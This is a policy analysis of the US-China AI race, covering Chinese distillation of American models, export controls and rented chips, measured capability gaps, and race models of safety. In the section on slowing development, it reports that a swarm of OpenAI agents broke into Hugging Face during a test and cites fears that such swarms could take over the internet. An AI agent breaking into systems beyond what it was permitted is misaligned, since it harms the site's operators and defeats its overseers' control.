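| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 |
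| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 |

For comparison, Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The exchanges DeepSeek collected could have taught a model a narrow skill, but Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next major model. MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to make a meaningful difference to their models.

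Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. It also has the records. It said other companies had seen some of the same users on their services. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' answers. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming anyone.

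On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named these four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that distillation was the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

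In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It put the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more, based on Anthropic's figures, which SCSP warned nobody had independently verified. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. They drew on classified briefings, consultations with American developers and the September advisory. The later reports therefore add little independent public evidence, though the classified briefings may have included independent evidence that isn't public.

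### China's reply

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the next day. It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Most of its reply defended the practice rather than disputing particular campaigns. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment, AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

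The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that one American company, Thinking Machines, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from it. The example shows that distillation is ordinary practice, but it doesn't rebut the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

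Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

### Problems with the advisory's dates

The advisory lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve were available. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

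The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. This would explain most of the list, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been released by the middle of 2025, so either the list or the period must be wrong. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning to make R1.

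The entry on MiniMax has a similar problem. It says the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November. The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3, though the agencies may have records he can't see.

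None of this disproves the accusation that these companies distilled American models. But the advisory is better evidence that DeepSeek used American models during 2025 than that it needed them for the original R1, which persuaded many people that China had caught up.

### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

If distillation were the core of Chinese AI progress, that progress would stall without it. The advisory infers distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that these companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not worthwhile. That is a good reason to think it helps, but a company will also pay for a modest benefit, especially if it is cheap.

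Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. But much of what Reuters describes is the training of small models that factories can afford to run. This shows that distillation is widespread, but not that the best Chinese models depend on it.

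Most independent researchers who have examined the question reject the strong claim. Toner considers it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. Lambert does not think it is crucial, though he has a stake in the question too, because he builds open models with similar data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a June essay, calls the technique very useful for teaching a model its first reasoning skills but far from the main source of Chinese progress. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Companies that mainly copied would have less reason to experiment so much.

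SCSP, which takes the threat seriously, admits that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. CNAS gives the example of coding, where Chinese models come closer to American ones than they do in abstract puzzles. Coding skill may be easier to extract, or Chinese companies may have put their limited resources into coding because customers pay for it.

A proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

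### How much compute it saves

The most useful available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that distillation can bring a developer close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Savings on a single skill can be much larger. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed similar models trained on six times as much data. Olmo 3 also had other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

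The formula used earlier for stolen methods gives a rough idea of what this means in time. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and year-old methods was 15 months behind. If distillation is worth three to five times as much compute, then:

months saved = 12 × log(3) ÷ log(15) ≈ 5, or 12 × log(5) ÷ log(15) ≈ 7

This would cut the lag to between eight and ten months. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Epoch AI's examples come largely from developers with full access to the teacher model, and because the leaders also distil their own models, so part of the benefit goes to both sides. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily measure the effect as a gap in time.

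Distillation also moves part of the work onto American chips. A developer that buys answers from an American model doesn't need its own chips to generate that data, so it can use them for something else. This partly offsets the export controls on chips. Since compute is the Chinese companies' main constraint, this is perhaps the strongest reason to take distillation seriously.

American officials have also claimed that developers who copy a model cannot overtake the developer of the original. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. The White House said in an April memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of the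 Chinese model GLM 5.1. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well.

### Defences

By late 2026 American developers had made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic had also built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and tightened its identity checks on some kinds of account. Companies shared information about unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, as Fudan University notes in a critical account of the American campaign. The September advisory recommended that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training.

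These measures can hurt ordinary customers. A scientist who asks thousands of similar questions may appear to be copying the model, and might never learn that it was giving her worse answers. Toner warned that stricter controls would also block legitimate use and could draw resources away from other threats, such as hacking and disloyal staff.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies can't solve the problem without the government's help. A developer sees only what happens on its own service, and cloud companies that sell the same models have often promised customers privacy. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible.

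There is little sign that any of this slowed Chinese developers. The campaign that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba began two months after the February disclosures, and in six weeks it produced more exchanges than the other three companies' campaigns combined, though Anthropic may have become better at detecting such campaigns. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, but defences introduced in the autumn would mostly affect models that had not yet been released.

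Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback, and that independent start-ups would suffer most because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

### Who gains most

In East Germany, industries already close to the West German level gained most from stolen technology. Distillation partly fits this pattern, because larger student models retain more from a teacher model's outputs. To turn copied answers into a leading model, a developer also needs a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning, both of which the best Chinese companies have.

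But the benefit of distillation does not keep growing as the follower gets closer, because the follower has less to learn from a model that is only slightly ahead. Lambert thinks distillation already matters less than it did, since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, and gives a physics test called CritPt as an example. Companies that are strong in general but weak in a particular skill therefore probably gain the most.

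Relying on a rival model's answers may also weaken a follower's own research, as stolen technology seems to have done in East Germany. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, says Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." CNAS suspects that China has few companies supplying expert-written training data because its developers can get such data from American models. Interconnected predicts that a Chinese data industry would soon appear if developers had to pay for the data.

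## Chip controls and the measured gap between American and Chinese AI

A Chinese developer can copy an American model's answers over the internet, but it still needs chips to train its own model on those answers. Chips are also the only ingredient of AI that customs officers can stop at a border. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes into them.

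China's other strengths don't make up for its shortage of chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn it into compute without advanced chips and memory. The shortage also makes it harder for Chinese companies to hire, because their researchers have less freedom to try out ideas.

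### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls.

At first a chip needed a licence only if it combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China versions with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the equipment controls and came with limits on sales of fast memory.

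Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required authorisation to export advanced chips to most countries, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It had also blocked sales of the H20 chip in April, but allowed them again that summer.

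The American government went further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain sales to China and had them judge each application separately. This opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than the H20. The rule limits shipments of each chip to China to half of what American customers receive, and requires buyers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The Chinese government then told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry.

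### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also got American chips that they could not legally import. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that China Telecom used a data centre containing Nvidia's restricted B300 chips. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

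Renting gave Chinese companies access to more chips than smuggling did. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover Chinese companies renting time on chips abroad. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. That year, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data online could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

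On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this kind of rental. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the threshold. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for its advanced American chips if it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Officials calculate this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

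990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which reprints a Reuters report of 26 November, gives roughly the same figure, 750. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to do the 3 × 10^24 operations that went into Moonshot's Kimi K2. They would need more than two years for the largest released Chinese model, which used nearly seven times as much compute. A developer can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between data centres, because centres that share a workload count as one.

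Operators that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. In its guidance of 1 December, the bureau set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and promised to consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

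### How much compute each country has

The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and produces about 50 times as much. American chips will make up about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. These figures are consistent, since without that two-thirds the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 16 to 48, close to the production ratio of 50. But the estimates may draw on the same chip counts, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

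In mid-2025 an Epoch AI inventory of known computing clusters put about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. The true ratio could be quite different, as the inventory covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Nobody outside the trade has a full count of smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Researchers also have to decide whether chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia count towards China's total, Malaysia's or neither. Measuring chips by operations per second overstates the capability of those with slow memory or poor connections, which is a particular problem for Chinese chips.

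National compute totals are also a poor guide to how much one developer can use for research. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, including customers abroad.

### How to calculate a gap in months

A gap in months is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Epoch AI calculates it from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of tests into one score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to those two. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so:

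gap = today − the last day on which the best American score was no more than one point above today's best Chinese score

These scores come from Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models:

| Model | Country | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
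| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best Chinese score was 151.6. The best American score had last been at or below 152.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the gap was 154 days, or about five months. GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead, and according to Epoch AI the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the lead by that rate gives a rougher estimate of 5.2 months.

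Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro raised the American lead to nearly eight points, but the gap in months hardly changed, because K2.6 still matched the American models of the previous November. The gap in months grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly.

This helps explain the contradictory headlines of 2026. SCSP gives Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, a score of 158. The gap that day was 85 days by Epoch AI's rule, or less than three months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. If no Chinese model had clearly beaten K3 by early November, the gap would have grown to six and a half months, the figure 80,000 Hours gives.

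Small revisions to the scores can change the measured gap a lot. If K3's exact score were 158.4 instead of 158.0, GPT-5.5 Pro would count as its equal, and the gap in July would shrink further.

### Why the estimates differ

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, by Epoch AI's measure. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, and was four months at its narrowest. From January 2026 Epoch AI also measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, and found an average gap of four months, or eight points. If scores rise 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months, so the same scores can give a gap of either four months or seven.

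The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking and related skills, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. NDTV reported this as a general gap, but the institute had tested only those skills. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for Epoch AI, in which the best open-weight model was Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

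The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder suspected a political motive and pointed out that independent indices showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI also evaluated only one Chinese company's model, and another may have had a better one.

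| Evaluator | Comparison | Skills | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | General | 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, November 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
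| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, late 2026 | General | 6.5 |

Until recently, the best open-weight models and the best Chinese models were nearly all the same models. That overlap is shrinking as Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep the weights of their flagship models private and American companies release good open-weight models.

All these comparisons use models that evaluators can test. If an American company finishes a model four months before selling it and a Chinese company waits one month, the gap between their laboratories is three months longer than the public dates suggest. Anthropic gave few people access to Claude Mythos, for example. Developers' own results have a different problem, because they choose the tests. On the 35 that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught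 Up to the US Frontier?*

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. These figures can't be converted into months, and they tend to shrink as both countries' models approach the maximum score.

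### What the controls have caused

The gap fell from 14 months in May 2024 to a few months in January 2025, while the United States was tightening the chip controls it had introduced in October 2022. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years and Chinese companies could still rent chips. Without the controls, the gap might have closed sooner.

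People who think compute matters less than Washington believes can point to how little Chinese developers have needed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports American private investment in AI of $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese total. Bloomberg Intelligence argued that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies look for efficient methods and may accept slightly worse models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further after the release of Kimi K3, declaring that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

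The opposing argument is that Chinese developers stay close to American ones because they use American chips. These chips provide most of their compute. Moonshot, whose K3 model was the strongest sign that China might have caught up, rents chips and prefers overseas suppliers.

Both arguments can be right. The formula used earlier for stolen methods can give a rough idea of how much each factor contributes. If two countries have equally good methods but one has a sixteenth of the compute, then:

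lag in years = log(16) ÷ log(15) ≈ 1.02

That is about 12 months, close to the 13 months that researchers cited by 80,000 Hours expected from compute alone. The measured gap is about half that, so Chinese developers must be making up about six months in other ways. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, credits distillation with roughly half the difference. This leaves little for Chinese engineering to explain, though nobody has separated the two effects well.

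By the same formula, losing the American two-thirds of its compute would set China back by log(3) ÷ log(15) years, or about five months. The gap would then be nearly a year. If the controls have cut China's compute to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, they have set China back about six months. The delay may well be shorter, because Chinese companies could not have afforded unlimited chips. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

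### The reports of a nine-month gap

Around the end of November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, but it named no source for the figure. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, which Tom's Hardware had covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It then describes new difficulties for Chinese developers and concludes that the gap could grow. It also cites Barry's six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, although he measured only cyber skills.

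The main new evidence was the Reuters report in The Business Times, which quotes unnamed people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot but doesn't mention nine months. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation, and said the rental rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly have caused the original delay.

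Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot was already looking for chips to rent in Europe, and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. The sources may have had reasons to blame Washington for ordinary delays.

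Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would slow the updates that companies release between flagship models, while losing rented chips would hurt the large training runs behind the flagships. Companies also differ in how exposed they are. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do.

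Nine months is therefore a plausible guess. By Epoch AI's method, the gap would reach nine months in late January 2027 if no Chinese model had clearly beaten K3 by then. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, and a good score for that model, or for one from DeepSeek or ByteDance, would shorten the measured gap.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers have found it easier to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train them. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the rest. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Ascend chips. Huawei had sent engineers to work in DeepSeek's offices. According to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips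 instead and kept Huawei's for running it.

Training on Ascend chips is possible, though. In May 2025 Huawei said it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them. Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer, so this does not show that other developers could do the same. Z.AI and DeepSeek have since worked with Huawei on training systems. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western chips.

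Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and beats a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. China has the electricity for this approach, which uses far more of it, but lacks the extra chips and memory. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will have about a fifth of the memory speed of Nvidia's new Rubin chip and no more than a seventeenth of its top computing speed.

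The controls probably sped up the effort to replace Nvidia. Huawei had been making AI chips since before 2022, but most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software. In July 2025 Chinese chipmakers and AI companies formed an alliance to make their products work together, and DeepSeek began moving its software to Huawei's system. But the controls also limited the chips Huawei could make, because they deny it access to foreign chip factories, the best chipmaking machines and fast memory.

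Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. He has a financial interest in those sales, and the Chinese government has weakened his argument by discouraging purchases of the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them. Beijing seems determined to create a market for Huawei whether or not the controls stay, so looser controls might give Chinese developers more compute without slowing Huawei much.

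## What a lead in AI is worth, and how secrecy and spying affect a race

American AI models were about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones in late 2026. People who want to protect that lead say it gives the United States military advantage, bargaining power and time to make AI safe.

### Military advantage and bargaining power

The military claim usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of advantage. A state might gain weapons that subdue its rivals without affecting their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by escaping nuclear retaliation altogether, for example by locating all its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers.

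*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead in AI could also bring an economic lead. Robots that build more robots might raise growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade at most the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals'. A six-month lead would produce a much smaller gap, because at 30 per cent growth a year, a country that starts six months before an equal rival has an economy only 14 per cent larger.

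*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if its military power rose very suddenly and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If its power rose gradually, other states could keep up. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin.

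Anthropic argues that if democracies lead in AI, they can shape the rules and norms for its use. This is plausible for technical standards and for countries that buy American AI, but a lead gives less power over a rival that expects to catch up. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. China also has things to bargain with, such as critical minerals.

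### How far the lead allows a slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use the lead for safety. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

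Amodei proposed slowing AI development rather than halting it. Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Without China's agreement, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow by more, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible.

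By this reasoning the present lead, measured at about half a year, is too short. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" for safety work would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, his company has described a future in which the United States enforces tighter chip controls, restricts distillation, and as a result leads by 12 to 24 months, about the extra time he wants.

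Qian replies that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington had no clear answer when she asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", and American policy seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better. She attributes this to anxiety. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point instead to China's talent, electricity or data, but she argues that none of these would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. Without a target, people can keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation indefinitely.

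Setting a target is hard because nobody knows how long the safety work will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

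Smaller slowdowns would fit within the present lead. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) supports a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would cause a delay of about two weeks if it continued. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

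Slowing by a month may also shorten the American lead by less than a month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models and copy efficient methods that American companies have already proved. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and copying. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to work with older examples.

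In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers America's advantage in compute more important than its lead in months. He puts that advantage at nine to one, lower than some other estimates. A leading American company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could spend part of its compute on safety and still keep pace. But he calls the lead "functionally illusory" while China can steal weights or methods, and hopes that companies would use a slowdown to improve their security.

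### How long it takes to rebuild a lead

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. The leader is ahead by as much progress as it makes in six months. Spies copy the weights of its best model, and the lead falls to zero. From then on the follower advances at half the leader's pace:

months to rebuild = 6 ÷ (leader's pace − follower's pace) = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12

After a year, the leader has made twelve months of progress and the follower six, which restores the leader's old six-month lead. The follower's assumed speed, half the leader's, is close to Parrack's estimate. If the leader is 1.9 times as fast, rebuilding the lead takes nearly 13 months.

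The result changes if AI speeds up research or the thief has more compute. In the table, a pace of 1 is the leader's pace at the time of the theft.

| After the theft | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 0.5 | 12 |
| AI doubles the pace of both | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| The stolen model speeds up the follower's research | 1 | 0.8 | 30 |
| The follower has enough compute to match the leader | 1 | 1 | Never |
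| The follower has enough compute to go faster | 1 | 1.2 | Never, as the follower pulls ahead |

A leader may also lose time responding to the theft. If it stops research for three months to repair its security, the basic case takes 18 months instead of 12.

Faster research shortens the rebuilding, but it also shortens the time a given lead in capability provides for safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems that do their own research make progress ten times as fast. A lead worth six months of today's progress would then last about 18 days.

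All of this assumes that the theft brings the follower fully level, though stolen weights alone might leave it somewhat behind.

### What the race models show

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

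A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. A team that loses gets 1 − *e* if there is no disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

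In this model, a lead of 0.2 with full enmity allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. A theft that removed the whole lead would reduce safety to zero in the model.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information can make a race more dangerous. The percentages below are average chances of disaster in their model, solved for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

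| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are chooses its precautions for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, it takes fewer precautions to have a chance of winning. A leader that learns its rival is close behind also takes fewer, to stay ahead. Adding competitors increases the danger too. With full enmity and no information, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

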